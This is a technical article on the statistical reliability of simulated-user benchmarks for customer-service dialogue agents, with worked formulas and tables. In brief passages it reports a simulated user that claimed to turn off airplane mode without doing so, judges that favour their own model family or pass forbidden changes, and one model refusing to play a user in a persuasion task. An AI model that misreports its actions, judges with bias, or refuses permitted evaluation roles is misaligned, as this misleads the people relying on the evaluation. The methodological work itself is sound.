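An unchanged dialogue system can get a different success rate each time someone tests it. This variation has five main causes, and a tester can measure the effect of each by changing only that one.

| Source of variation | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Test on other tasks of the same kind |
| Random wording by the user and the system | Run the same tasks again |
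| Model playing the user | Swap the user's model |
| The user's prompt | Reword the prompt |
| Version of a model | Run the old and new versions side by side |

Published margins of error often cover only random variation in wording between runs. Seshadri and colleagues, for example, report a standard deviation over three runs of the same tasks, as does *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench.

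### Repeated attempts at the same task

Yao and colleagues measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. The tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and calculates:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the successful ones. With 5 successes in 8 attempts, there are 28 pairs of attempts, and both succeed in 10 of them, so pass^2 is 10/28, or 0.36. Squaring the success rate would give (5/8)², or 0.39, which is slightly too high because it also counts each attempt paired with itself.

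Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In this example, it would be 25/28, or 0.89. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can test several solutions and keep one that works. A customer usually has only one conversation, so pass^k is more relevant to customer service.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would be only 2% (0.612⁸). The actual figure is much higher because some tasks are reliably easy. For example, if GPT-4o always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each of the others, it would succeed in 61% of single attempts and have a pass^8 of 25%, nearly all of it from the easy tasks.

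Pass^k also penalises the system for the simulated user's mistakes. In the τ²-bench audit, 12% of the shop conversations contained a critical user error. If these errors occurred at random at that rate in every task, even a perfect system would have a pass^8 of only 0.88⁸, or 36%. If they always occurred in the same few tasks, its pass^8 could be as high as 88%. The audit covered GPT-4.1, but the 2024 figures used an older model as the user, so the effect on them is unknown.

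Setting the temperature to zero does not make every run the same. Barres and colleagues set it to zero for both the simulated user and the system, and pass^k still fell as k rose.

GPT-4o's scores are now well below those of current systems. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page lists a February 2026 run by Sierra in which Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, succeeded on 84.4% of shop tasks, 81.5% of airline tasks and 97.8% of telecom tasks. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) reports a success rate of up to 88.6% for GPT-5.5 on the shop tasks. Neither result is directly comparable with GPT-4o's 61.2%, because the tasks and the simulated user have changed. High single-attempt scores don't guarantee consistency. With an 84.4% success rate, pass^8 could be from 26%, if all the tasks were equally hard, to 84%, if every attempt at a given task had the same result.

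### The error in a single run

Suppose a system succeeds on 60% of the 115 shop tasks in one run. If those tasks are a random sample of the requests that customers might make, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and true success rates, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 115) = 0.046, or about 4.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of 60%, from 51% to 69%. For the 50 airline tasks, a success rate of 35% has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

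Running the same tasks again reduces only the part of this error that comes from random wording. For N tasks with n runs each:

(standard error)² = (variation between tasks) / N + (variation between runs) / (N × n)

The first term does not contain n, so more runs cannot reduce it. If all 115 tasks involved returns, a thousand runs would give a precise success rate for returns but no information about address changes.

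Seshadri and colleagues ran all the shop tasks three times with each of four models as the user, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the standard error comes from variation between runs and how much from the choice of tasks. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 points across the models, and the pooled value is about 2.7 points. At GPT-4o's success rate in that study, 67.8%, the total standard error for one run is about 4.4 points. Subtracting the variance between runs leaves a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of tasks.

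| Runs of the same 115 tasks | Error from wording | Error from choice of tasks | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

These estimates are approximate because three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. They suggest that a tester who can afford eight runs would learn more from writing new tasks, if possible, than from repeating the same ones. Halving the 3.5 points would take about 460 tasks.

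Comparing two systems on the same tasks is more precise because a hard task tends to lower both scores, which cancels much of the error. The difference may still not hold for other tasks if the systems are good at different things.

### Changing the model that plays the user

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the system and changed only the model that played the customer.

| Simulated user | Success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
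|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The gap of almost nine points between the two Claude models is probably too large to be due to random wording, but the differences between the other three users could be. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that scores may be more stable when the user and the system are similar models, because the standard deviation was lower with GPT-4o as the user than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only three runs each, however, a difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

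Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have produced more successes because it is more capable, and so should forget fewer conditions and make fewer mistakes that leave the system with an impossible task. It may also have seen the test during training, since τ-bench has been public from June 2024. A model that had read the answer for Mei Davis, for instance, might steer the conversation towards returning the bottle. Seshadri and colleagues say they cannot easily separate the two explanations.

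Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one group of results in December 2025 because the examples shown to the system included tasks from the test. That leak was in a file of demonstrations, so it is not evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seen the tasks. Researchers could check for this by writing new tasks of the same kind and testing both Claude models as the user before publishing them. If the gap disappeared, earlier exposure to the tasks would be the more likely explanation.

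Jain and Sandhu provide some evidence that the user model's capability matters. They kept GPT-5.5 as the system and had seven models play the user in 375 tasks across the airline, shop, telecom and banking services. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each user had followed all its instructions.

| Simulated user | Success, all services | Success, shop | Conversations in which the user followed every instruction |
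|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 88.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 86.0% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.7% | 76.3% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 72.0% | 72.8% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 71.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 58.8% | 59.9% |

GPT-5.5's success rate in the shop varied by almost 30 points depending on the user model. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per user, but chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

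The system's success rate depended on the kind of mistake the simulated user made. When the user abandoned its goal, stopped early or accepted the wrong outcome, the success rate was about 52 points lower on average. When the user gave details before the system asked, it was only about four points lower. Qwen3.6-35B's most common mistake was giving details too early, which explains how it could break its instructions so often and still produce a high success rate. In successful conversations, the system made about one fewer tool call on average when the user gave details early, so the test was easier even though the success rate barely changed.

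A newer model does not always make a better simulated user. In the shop, the success rate was 13 percentage points lower with GPT-5.4 mini than with GPT-4.1 mini.

### Whether the ranking changes too

A developer choosing between systems could ignore these shifts if a new user raised or lowered every score equally. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes how its researchers trained an open model of that name, includes a test of this. Three versions of Claude Sonnet played the user for four systems, with four attempts at each τ²-bench task. These are the shop results:

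| System | Sonnet 4 as user | Sonnet 4.5 as user | Sonnet 5 as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air (early version) | 69.1% | 84.6% | 86.6% |
| INTELLECT-3 | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 68.2% | 82.2% | 86.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.0% | 74.8% | 80.7% |

When the simulated user changed from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5, GLM-4.5-Air gained 23.7 points and INTELLECT-3 gained 7.3. INTELLECT-3 was almost level with the leader with Sonnet 4 as the user, but last and 11 points behind with Sonnet 5. Rufus-Air stayed first throughout, although its final lead of 0.2 points is meaningless. In telecom, where the systems' scores were much further apart, the ranking was the same with all three simulated users. Changing the simulated user is therefore most likely to affect the ranking of systems with similar scores.

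In the telecom results, all four systems did worse with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with Sonnet 4, then better with Sonnet 5. Neither of the two explanations for Sonnet 4.5's higher scores, greater capability and greater exposure, would predict that dip.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* compares simulated rankings of nine assistants with a ranking based on real users' satisfaction. Kendall's tau was 0.67 for the SimulatorArena method with GPT-5 mini as the user, and 0.44 for the paper's own method with Claude Sonnet 5. If there were no ties, the GPT-5 mini simulator reversed six of the 36 pairs of assistants and the Claude simulator reversed ten, although the Claude simulator scored higher overall for resembling users. The methods differed as well as the models, so the choice of model may not explain the gap.

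Published tables often combine results obtained with different simulated users. According to *Rufus-Air*, the testing company Artificial Analysis uses a Qwen3 model to play the τ²-bench customer, while some developers do not report which model they use. Sierra used GPT-5.2 as the customer for the Qwen3.5 result above. A difference of several points between systems in such a table may come entirely from the difference in simulated users.

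### Changing the prompt

The same model can also behave differently with a new prompt. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, the success rate on their 18 selected tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. With five runs per task, the difference is three conversations out of 90, which could easily be chance. Giving the user a name and a home city seemed to matter more. The success rate was 55.6% for customers from Mumbai, 51.1% for Nairobi and 47.8% for Lagos, with standard deviations of four to seven points between runs.

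*J-tau* compares its results with those from SEATau, another benchmark with a Japanese version, which gives the simulated user a different prompt. The differences were large and went in both directions. On the shop tasks, Kimi-K3 succeeded 49.1% of the time in J-tau and 69.0% in SEATau, while gpt-oss-120b succeeded 75.7% of the time in J-tau and 62.9% in SEATau. Kimi-K3 ranked sixth of seven systems on J-tau and tied for second on SEATau.

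The difference in scores probably has causes besides the prompt. SEATau had fewer failures caused by the simulated user, which should have raised scores, yet five of the seven systems did worse on its shop tasks. The wording or content of the tasks may also differ. Changing only the prompt on one benchmark would isolate its effect.

### One model family in several roles

The simulated user, the system and the judge in a test can all be models from the same family. This could favour that family in two ways.

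The simulated user and the system may communicate unusually well if both are GPT models. Suppose a scenario calls for "the cheapest version" of a chair without making clear whether the colour must stay the same. Two GPT models might interpret this in the same way because of their similar training, while a system from another company might interpret it differently. The conversation would then go more smoothly for the GPT system, and the database check would record a real success, but that success would depend on pairing the system with that user.

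Detecting this requires at least two systems and two users in every combination. In an invented example:

| | GPT user | Claude user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT system | 70% | 60% |
| Claude system | 62% | 64% |

The GPT system leads by eight points with the GPT user and trails by four with the Claude user, so a tester who tried only one user would pick the system from that user's family. Seshadri and colleagues and Jain and Sandhu each tested one system with several users, a design that cannot separate such an effect from the general quality of each user, but their results show no obvious family advantage. GPT-4o did better with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user than with GPT-4o, and GPT-5.5 did better with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with either GPT user, though both GPT users were small models.

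The judge may also favour text from its own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates this bias statistically for several models. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. However, two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, Llama 3 8B scored its own too low, and Llama and Mistral judges did not favour their families. The bias is small, about the size of a 0.02 difference in score between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it matters mainly when systems have similar scores.

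This kind of favouritism affects satisfaction ratings and judged success, but not a database check. It doesn't always decide the result. In Kazi and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4 judge passed Llama 3 slightly more often than it passed GPT-4.

A simple precaution is to repeat the test with other model families. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) repeated experiments that originally used Gemini models, this time training Qwen3 models to play the user and using GPT-5.6 to judge how well the simulated users followed their instructions. It ranked four simulation methods by how much the users' errors varied. After five turns, the ranking was the same for Gemini and Qwen3, but after two turns, two of the methods were in the opposite order.

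Repeating the test with the same judge is much less informative. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations on the τ²-bench airline and shop tasks. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations, the system made a change the policy forbade, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A stronger judge passed six, while a simple rule that compared expected changes with actual ones caught all 11.

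### Tasks refined with GPT-4 Turbo

The tasks can favour a model family. Yao and colleagues revised the τ-bench scenarios after trial runs with GPT-4 Turbo, so they were more likely to find wording that confused GPT-4 Turbo than wording that confused other models, such as Claude.

The answers could carry the same bias. Yao and colleagues say that task writers could copy and edit the system's actions to produce the correct solution, which was easier than starting from scratch. If GPT-4 Turbo made a plausible mistake and the writer missed it, that mistake would become the correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo would then tend to pass, while a system that got the task right would fail.

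| System in 2024 | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4-32k | 56.5% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |

The three GPT-4 models scored at least 12 points higher than Claude 3 Opus on the shop tasks, each of which the researchers had run more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Opus matched them. This difference would be expected if revising the tasks with GPT-4 Turbo had helped GPT-4 models, but Claude 3 Opus may have been worse at the shop tasks anyway. A GPT-4 model also played the customer throughout, so the advantage could have come from the simulated user. Rewriting some of the tasks with Claude in place of GPT-4 Turbo would help separate these causes.

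### Retired versions

Exactly repeating an old result requires the same version of every model, but many GPT-4 versions are no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the shutdown dates for older models, and a later version of the page covers the rest.

| Model | Connection with the studies above | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | User in Kazi and colleagues' experiments | 28 September 2026 |
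| gpt-4-0613 | User in the original τ-bench | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | Last version of GPT-4 Turbo | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | First version of GPT-4o | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 versions | Later versions of GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 | Only listed version of GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | User in τ²-bench | 14 January 2027 |

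As of December 2026, the later GPT-4o versions, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini still work. On 14 October, OpenAI gave three months' notice of their retirement, although on the same page it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated access after a shutdown. The newer GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini shut down on 11 December 2026, and GPT-5.1 follows in April 2027.

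Other companies retire models too. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in the published version of τ-bench, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025.

Papers often give only a model's general name, which makes their experiments harder to repeat. "GPT-4o" could mean any of three dated versions. Names such as gpt-4-turbo are aliases that point to a particular version, and a developer in the *Deprecation notice* thread complained that OpenAI's shutdown list mixed aliases with version names. The version also affects whether a model could have seen a benchmark during training. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it came out in May 2024, a month before τ-bench, but two of its three versions came out after τ-bench.

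Nobody can rerun the original τ-bench test through OpenAI's standard interface without gpt-4-0613, the model that played the user. Researchers can still rescore saved conversations, because the database check doesn't use that model. Rescoring can correct a faulty answer, but it can't show how a new system would have done with the same simulated user.

OpenAI suggests replacing gpt-4-0613 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna. Running the old and new simulated users side by side before the old model is shut down would show how far the scores move, but no single correction would work for every system. In the *Rufus-Air* shop results, the same change of simulated user raised one system's score by seven points and another's by nearly 24.

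An open model avoids the problem, since anyone can keep a copy of its weights. It isn't necessarily a worse simulated user. In Jain and Sandhu's test, Gemma 4 31B followed its instructions more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini, and cost less than two cents per conversation.

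## How to check a simulator and combine it with human tests

A score for how well a simulated user behaves is only as reliable as the measure that produces it, so the measure needs testing too. One way to test it is to deliberately make a simulated user behave worse and see whether its score falls.

### Ten deliberate defects

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who ran τ-bench with people), reports a test of this kind. It uses recorded sessions in which real people worked with AI systems to make things such as web apps, games, logos or automated workflows. It does not involve customer service.

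Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session and wrote a profile of the user, covering their goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played the user from this profile, starting with the person's own opening message and files. The researchers ran each session once with the normal simulated user and once with a damaged one, keeping the system the same. A measure counted as detecting the defect if the 95% confidence interval for the drop in score from the normal to the damaged version was entirely above zero.

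They tried this on four existing sets of measures: those of SimulatorArena, *VISTA* and SWE-Together (a test of coding assistants), and the behavioural part of the likeness index from Zhou and colleagues. A set counted as catching the defect if any of its measures did.

| Defect | What the damaged user does | Sets that caught it (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses the mistakes of one chosen system | 0 |
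| Approval of broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | 1 |
| Early stop | Stops after about half as many turns as the real user | 1 |
| Changed goal | Steers towards a plausible but different product | 1 |
| Lost requirements | Forgets conditions that the opening message leaves out | 1 |
| Changed style | Writes formally, tersely or bureaucratically | 2 |
| Changed language | Switches language after the opening message | 2 |
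| Grudge | Stays dissatisfied however good the work is | 3 |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | 3 |
| Debugging | Diagnoses faults and suggests fixes | 3 |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six defects, VISTA caught five, and the likeness index caught none.

None of the four sets detected favouritism, although it changed the systems' scores and ranks. Each conversation looks normal on its own, because the user has the right goal and manner and is only quicker to forgive one system than another. The researchers' own ranking measure narrowly detected it, with agreement with the reference ranking falling by 0.04 (interval 0.02 to 0.08). On SimulatorArena's measure, agreement fell by 0.03, with an interval that just reached zero. Both drops are smaller than the 0.056 by which Kendall's tau falls when one pair among nine systems is reversed. In customer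 service, favouritism, like a biased judge, would distort satisfaction ratings more than it would distort a database check.

Simulated users that approved broken work scored higher than undamaged ones on all three of VISTA's measures. These measures assess whether a user stays consistent with its profile, knowledge and goal, and a user that agrees to everything may rarely contradict itself.

The likeness index's zero is partly due to sample size. The researchers scored 100 conversations at a time, which left wide margins of error. When they changed the user's writing style, the index fell in 91% of random samples, short of the 97.5% their criterion required.

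Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own set of measures, which detected all ten defects. They designed it in response to the gaps they had found, so it had an advantage over the others. Some of its detections were weak. For the early stop, its best measure for individual conversations favoured the undamaged version in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half.

Reading transcripts is not a reliable substitute. When human raters compared damaged and undamaged conversations, they identified the damaged one 56% of the time (counting "unsure" as half right), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

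These sessions had no company policy, customer database or single correct outcome, so the detection counts may not hold for customer service. The method would still work there. A tester could run the task with and without Mei Davis's wish to know how much each option would save, then score both conversations against the original scenario. If the score did not fall when that line was missing, the tester would know not to rely on it to detect missing instructions.

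### Three levels of checking

The researchers' own measures cover three levels. The first is whether simulated users' reactions rank systems in the same order as real users' reactions. The second compares simulated and real users as groups on the mix of requests, complaints and approvals, the length of messages and conversations, how much more negative users become after an error, and how much of the information comes from the user. The third compares each simulated conversation with the person it is based on, to see whether the simulation kept that person's goal, requirements and personality.

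The researchers scored six simulators on 351 sessions. Three of them used the researchers' own profiles with different models.

| Simulator | Ranking of systems | Group behaviour | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | **87** | 83 |
| SimulatorArena with GPT-5 mini | **57** | 79 | 74 |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | **84** |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
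| τ²-bench prompt with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator led at all three levels. GPT-4.1 with the τ²-bench prompt came close to the best on group behaviour but came second to last on ranking. MIMESIS, which had beaten several much larger models on the likeness index, came last at two levels. It received only the system's messages and could not inspect the files it was supposed to judge, so the comparison may be unfair.

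Individual conversations need checking even when the group figures look good. In one example, a user wanted a complete package for a video channel, including a logo and banner. The simulated user called both systems' packages "perfect", although one system delivered image files and the other supplied only prompts for the user to paste into an image generator.

The measures at the second and third levels can also mislead. Making the simulated user stop early improved the group score, because the undamaged version wrote more turns than real people and cutting it short brought the lengths closer. At the third level, a real user asked the system for ideas and chose a channel about alternate history, while the simulated user chose one about digital mysteries. The judge reported a major change of goal, although a different system would suggest different ideas. This problem is smaller in customer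 service, where the scenario fixes the goal in advance.

A simulator can rank systems much as people do and still give them scores that are far off. In *AutoSim*, the simulator ranked search systems much as human assessors did in three years of tests, with Kendall's tau between 0.66 and 0.91. It did so even without its persona. However, a simulator that relied only on prompting found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users had found none. A developer using such a simulator could pick the right search system but release it too early.

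The reference ranking also has to measure the right thing. *GAUGE* (2026) compares the verdicts of simulated users and judges with an outcome that a program can verify, and finds that their approval is unrelated to task success. So a simulator could perfectly reproduce people's satisfaction ranking and still favour a system that completes fewer tasks.

### Whether the user followed its scenario

In customer service, testers can check the simulated user against its scenario. Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 turn each scenario and the general user instructions into four to eight criteria, each with a quotation showing its source. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without being told which model had played the user, and a conversation passed only if the user met every criterion.

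The simulated user broke at least one criterion in 24.4% of the conversations where the system succeeded, so success rates hid many user mistakes. In telecom, the system's success rate was 94.7% with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as the user, but Claude met all its criteria in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%. In one successful conversation, Gemma 4 26B told the system that it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool to do so.

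On the telecom tasks, a program can also check the judge by comparing the user's tool calls with the ones the solution requires. The user missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, and the judge had passed every criterion in 23 of those 54. The human check was small. One author reviewed ten whole tasks and 50 further criteria or judgments.

The most common violation was giving details before the system asked, which real users also do. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria about early disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth to third among the seven users and Gemma 4 26B fell from fourth to last.

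Zheng and colleagues used one list of 12 criteria for every conversation, in four groups: consistency with the facts, obedience to the scenario's rules, pursuit of the goal, and format. They combined the pass rates for the four groups, a to d, with a harmonic mean:

score = 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The harmonic mean gives extra weight to the worst group. A simulated user with pass rates of 90%, 90%, 90% and 30% across four groups has an ordinary average of 75% but a harmonic mean of 60%.

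With the τ²-bench prompt, the simulated user violated a constraint in 44.8% of shop conversations and left part of its goal incomplete in 18.5%. With Zheng and colleagues' agenda stack, these rates fell to 21.7% and 10.6%. They call a success "illusory" if the user broke any of the criteria. Between 48.1% and 60.6% of successes were illusory with the older methods, and 33.6% were with the stack. These shares are higher than Jain and Sandhu's 24.4%, but the two studies used different criteria, user models and judges. Zheng and colleagues used the same Qwen3 model as both the judge and the system, and did the human validation themselves.

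Zheng and colleagues suggest testing systems only on conversations in which the user met every criterion. This removes successes that came from shortcuts, but it can also change the mix of tasks. If users make more mistakes with complicated scenarios, the filter will discard more of the hard tasks, and it may discard different ones for each system. A tester could limit this by rerunning each discarded conversation until the user meets every criterion.

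### Adding simulated results to human ones

Even when a simulated user passes all these checks, a developer still does not know how often people would succeed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using simulated participants in research. One is to improve the simulation until it seems interchangeable with people. The other is to collect some human data and use it to statistically correct the simulated results, which supports valid conclusions if certain assumptions hold.

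*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for the second approach. It combines a small number of real measurements with many model predictions, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. For a dialogue system, the measurement is whether a person succeeded on a task, and the prediction is whether the simulated user did.

Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks with both people and a simulated user. In these invented results, people succeed on 62 tasks and the simulated user on 74:

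| | Simulated user succeeds | Simulated user fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person succeeds | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Person fails | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The developer then runs 1,000 more tasks with only the simulated user, which succeeds on 75% of them. The obvious correction is to subtract the 12-point gap, which gives 63%.

This estimate is less precise than the human results alone, which give 62% with a standard error of 4.9 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points because the 12-point gap comes from only 100 tasks and itself has a standard error of 5.2 points. Running more simulated conversations cannot reduce the uncertainty in that gap.

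Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the simulated results a weight, w:

estimate = human rate + w × (simulated rate on further tasks − simulated rate on shared tasks)

The estimate is the simple correction, 62 + (75 − 74) = 63%, when w = 1, and the human result alone when w = 0. The best weight is the one that gives the smallest standard error.

Finding the weight requires two variances and a covariance. The variance of a success-or-failure result is the success rate times one minus that rate, which gives 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356 for people and 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924 for the simulated user. The covariance measures how much the two tend to succeed on the same tasks. It is the share of tasks on which both succeed minus the share expected if their results were unrelated, which gives 0.54 − 0.62 × 0.74 = 0.0812.

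With n shared tasks and N further tasks, the standard error follows from:

(standard error)² = [human variance − 2w × covariance + w² × simulated variance] / n + w² × simulated variance / N

As w rises from zero, the covariance term at first reduces the error. The terms with w² eventually outweigh it. The error is smallest where the slope of this expression is zero:

−2 × covariance / n + 2w × simulated variance × (1/n + 1/N) = 0

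Solving for w gives:

w = covariance / [(1 + n/N) × simulated variance] = 0.0812 / (1.1 × 0.1924) = 0.38

The estimate is then 62 + 0.38 × (75 − 74), or 62.4%, with a standard error of 4.5 points.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (w = 0) | 62% | 4.9 points |
| Subtracting the gap (w = 1) | 63% | 5.3 points |
| Best weight (w = 0.38) | 62.4% | 4.5 points |

The developer would need about 115 human conversations to reach 4.5 points with people alone, so the 1,100 simulated conversations save about 15 human ones. Running 10,000 further tasks instead of 1,000 would raise the saving only to about 17.

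The correction assumes that the shared tasks and the further tasks come from the same population. If the 100 shared tasks were all returns and the other 1,000 included flight changes, the correction would be unreliable for flight changes. The model, prompt and scoring rule must also stay the same throughout. The weighted estimate is guaranteed to be at least as precise as the human one only in large samples, and with 100 tasks the weight is itself uncertain.

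A correction applies only to the system it was estimated for, as do a judge's error rates. A second system needs its own human conversations, because simulated tests may overstate its performance by more or less than they did for the first. The estimate also applies only to the study's participants, who may succeed more or less often than customers.

### Agreement on individual tasks

Substituting the best weight into the formula for the standard error shows what determines the saving:

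(standard error)² = (human variance / n) × [1 − r² / (1 + n/N)]

Here r is the correlation between human and simulated results on the same tasks, and in the example it is also about 0.38. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) likewise says the best weight is closely related to this correlation.

The formula does not include the gap between the two success rates. In every row of the next table, people succeed on 62 of the shared tasks and the simulated user on 74, so the gap stays at 12 points and only the overlap changes.

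| Tasks on which both succeed | Tasks with the same result | Best weight | Error, subtracting the gap | Error, best weight | Equivalent number of human conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 56 | 0.01 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 100 |
| 50 | 64 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 104 |
| 54 | 72 | 0.38 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 115 |
| 58 | 80 | 0.57 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 142 |
| 62 | 88 | 0.76 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 209 |

In the first row, the overlap is what chance would produce, so the simulated results add no information. In the last row, the simulated user succeeds on every task that people succeed on, and the simulation is worth more than 100 extra human conversations. A simulator with a low outcome calibration error could fall in any of these rows.

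Existing simulated users are probably near the top of the table. Kantharuban and Mueller's simulated users without personas scored 0.56 for matching individual outcomes. If their success rates had equalled the human rate, this score would correspond to a correlation of about 0.12, which would save about one human conversation in a test with 100 human and 1,000 further simulated conversations. On the same assumption, their best score, 0.62, would correspond to a correlation of 0.24 and save five or six. But that score needed a persona built from a person's own attempt at the task, and there would be no human attempts at the further tasks.

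Running the simulated user several times on each task and using its share of successes as the prediction should help, because it reduces the effect of chance on the simulated results. Chance still affects each human conversation, so even an excellent simulator may not reach the last row.

Published uses of the method with simulated people come from social science. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) applies a closely related correction to field experiments, using a language model to predict how participants would respond, and also expresses the gain as an equivalent number of people. Its Swedish experiment had 1,657 human participants in the sample used for the correction, so a 15% gain would be equivalent to adding about 250 people. The calculation is the same for a dialogue system, but a developer should measure the correlation on the system's own tasks before planning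 for fewer human tests.

### What to report

A reader can judge a simulated test only if the developer describes the simulated user as fully as the system.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| User model | Exact dated version and any reasoning setting |
| Prompt | Full text, including scenarios and personas |
| Temperature | Separate values for the user and the system |
| Stopping rule | Stop markers, turn limit, what counts as a turn, and the score for conversations that reach the limit |
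| User error rate | Share of conversations with a critical user error, the kinds of error counted, and who checked |
| Scoring rule | Benchmark version for a database check, or the judge's model and prompt |
| Runs | Number of attempts per task and the variation between them |

Jain and Sandhu report the first few items well, giving the exact version of the τ²-bench code, the temperature for all seven simulated users, and the reasoning settings. They also disclose that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended reasoning because their program did not pass that setting on. Without this detail, a reader might take its telecom result as typical of the model. But they had no human results to compare with.

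The user error rate should come from a sample that people have checked, as in the τ²-bench audit. If a judge then checks all the conversations, the report should give the judge's agreement with those people for each kind of error, because Jain and Sandhu's judge missed some skipped phone actions that a program could detect.

Developers should also repeat the test with several user models and publish the results for each model separately. Phan and colleagues evaluated the same systems with five user models, and one of them, Claude Opus 5, refused to play the user in a persuasion task. The resulting zeros did not measure the systems' ability, and an average over the five models would have hidden the refusals. Averaging can also hide a change in the ranking of systems.

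The last item is a human subset, in which people attempt a sample of the simulator's tasks with the same system. Zhou and colleagues' study is a large example. A smaller test might use 120 conversations, 40 each for airline, shop and telecom tasks. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error for each service would be about 7.7 points, so the developer could detect only a large problem in any one service.

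Within each service, the tasks should range from easy to hard. Zheng and colleagues found that a better simulated user raised success rates mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty. On the easiest tasks the system succeeded anyway, and on the most complex ones a 10.3-point improvement in the user's behaviour raised the success rate by only 2.8 points. Testing with humans on only the easiest and most complex tasks could therefore make a poor simulator look accurate.

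The developer should choose tasks at random within each level of difficulty. If hard tasks make up half of the human subset but a fifth of the full test, their results should count for a fifth of the overall rate. To use human effort more efficiently in later tests, the developer could assign more human conversations to the kinds of task on which the simulated user and people have disagreed before. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) takes a similar approach, using past surveys to predict which questions most need human answers.
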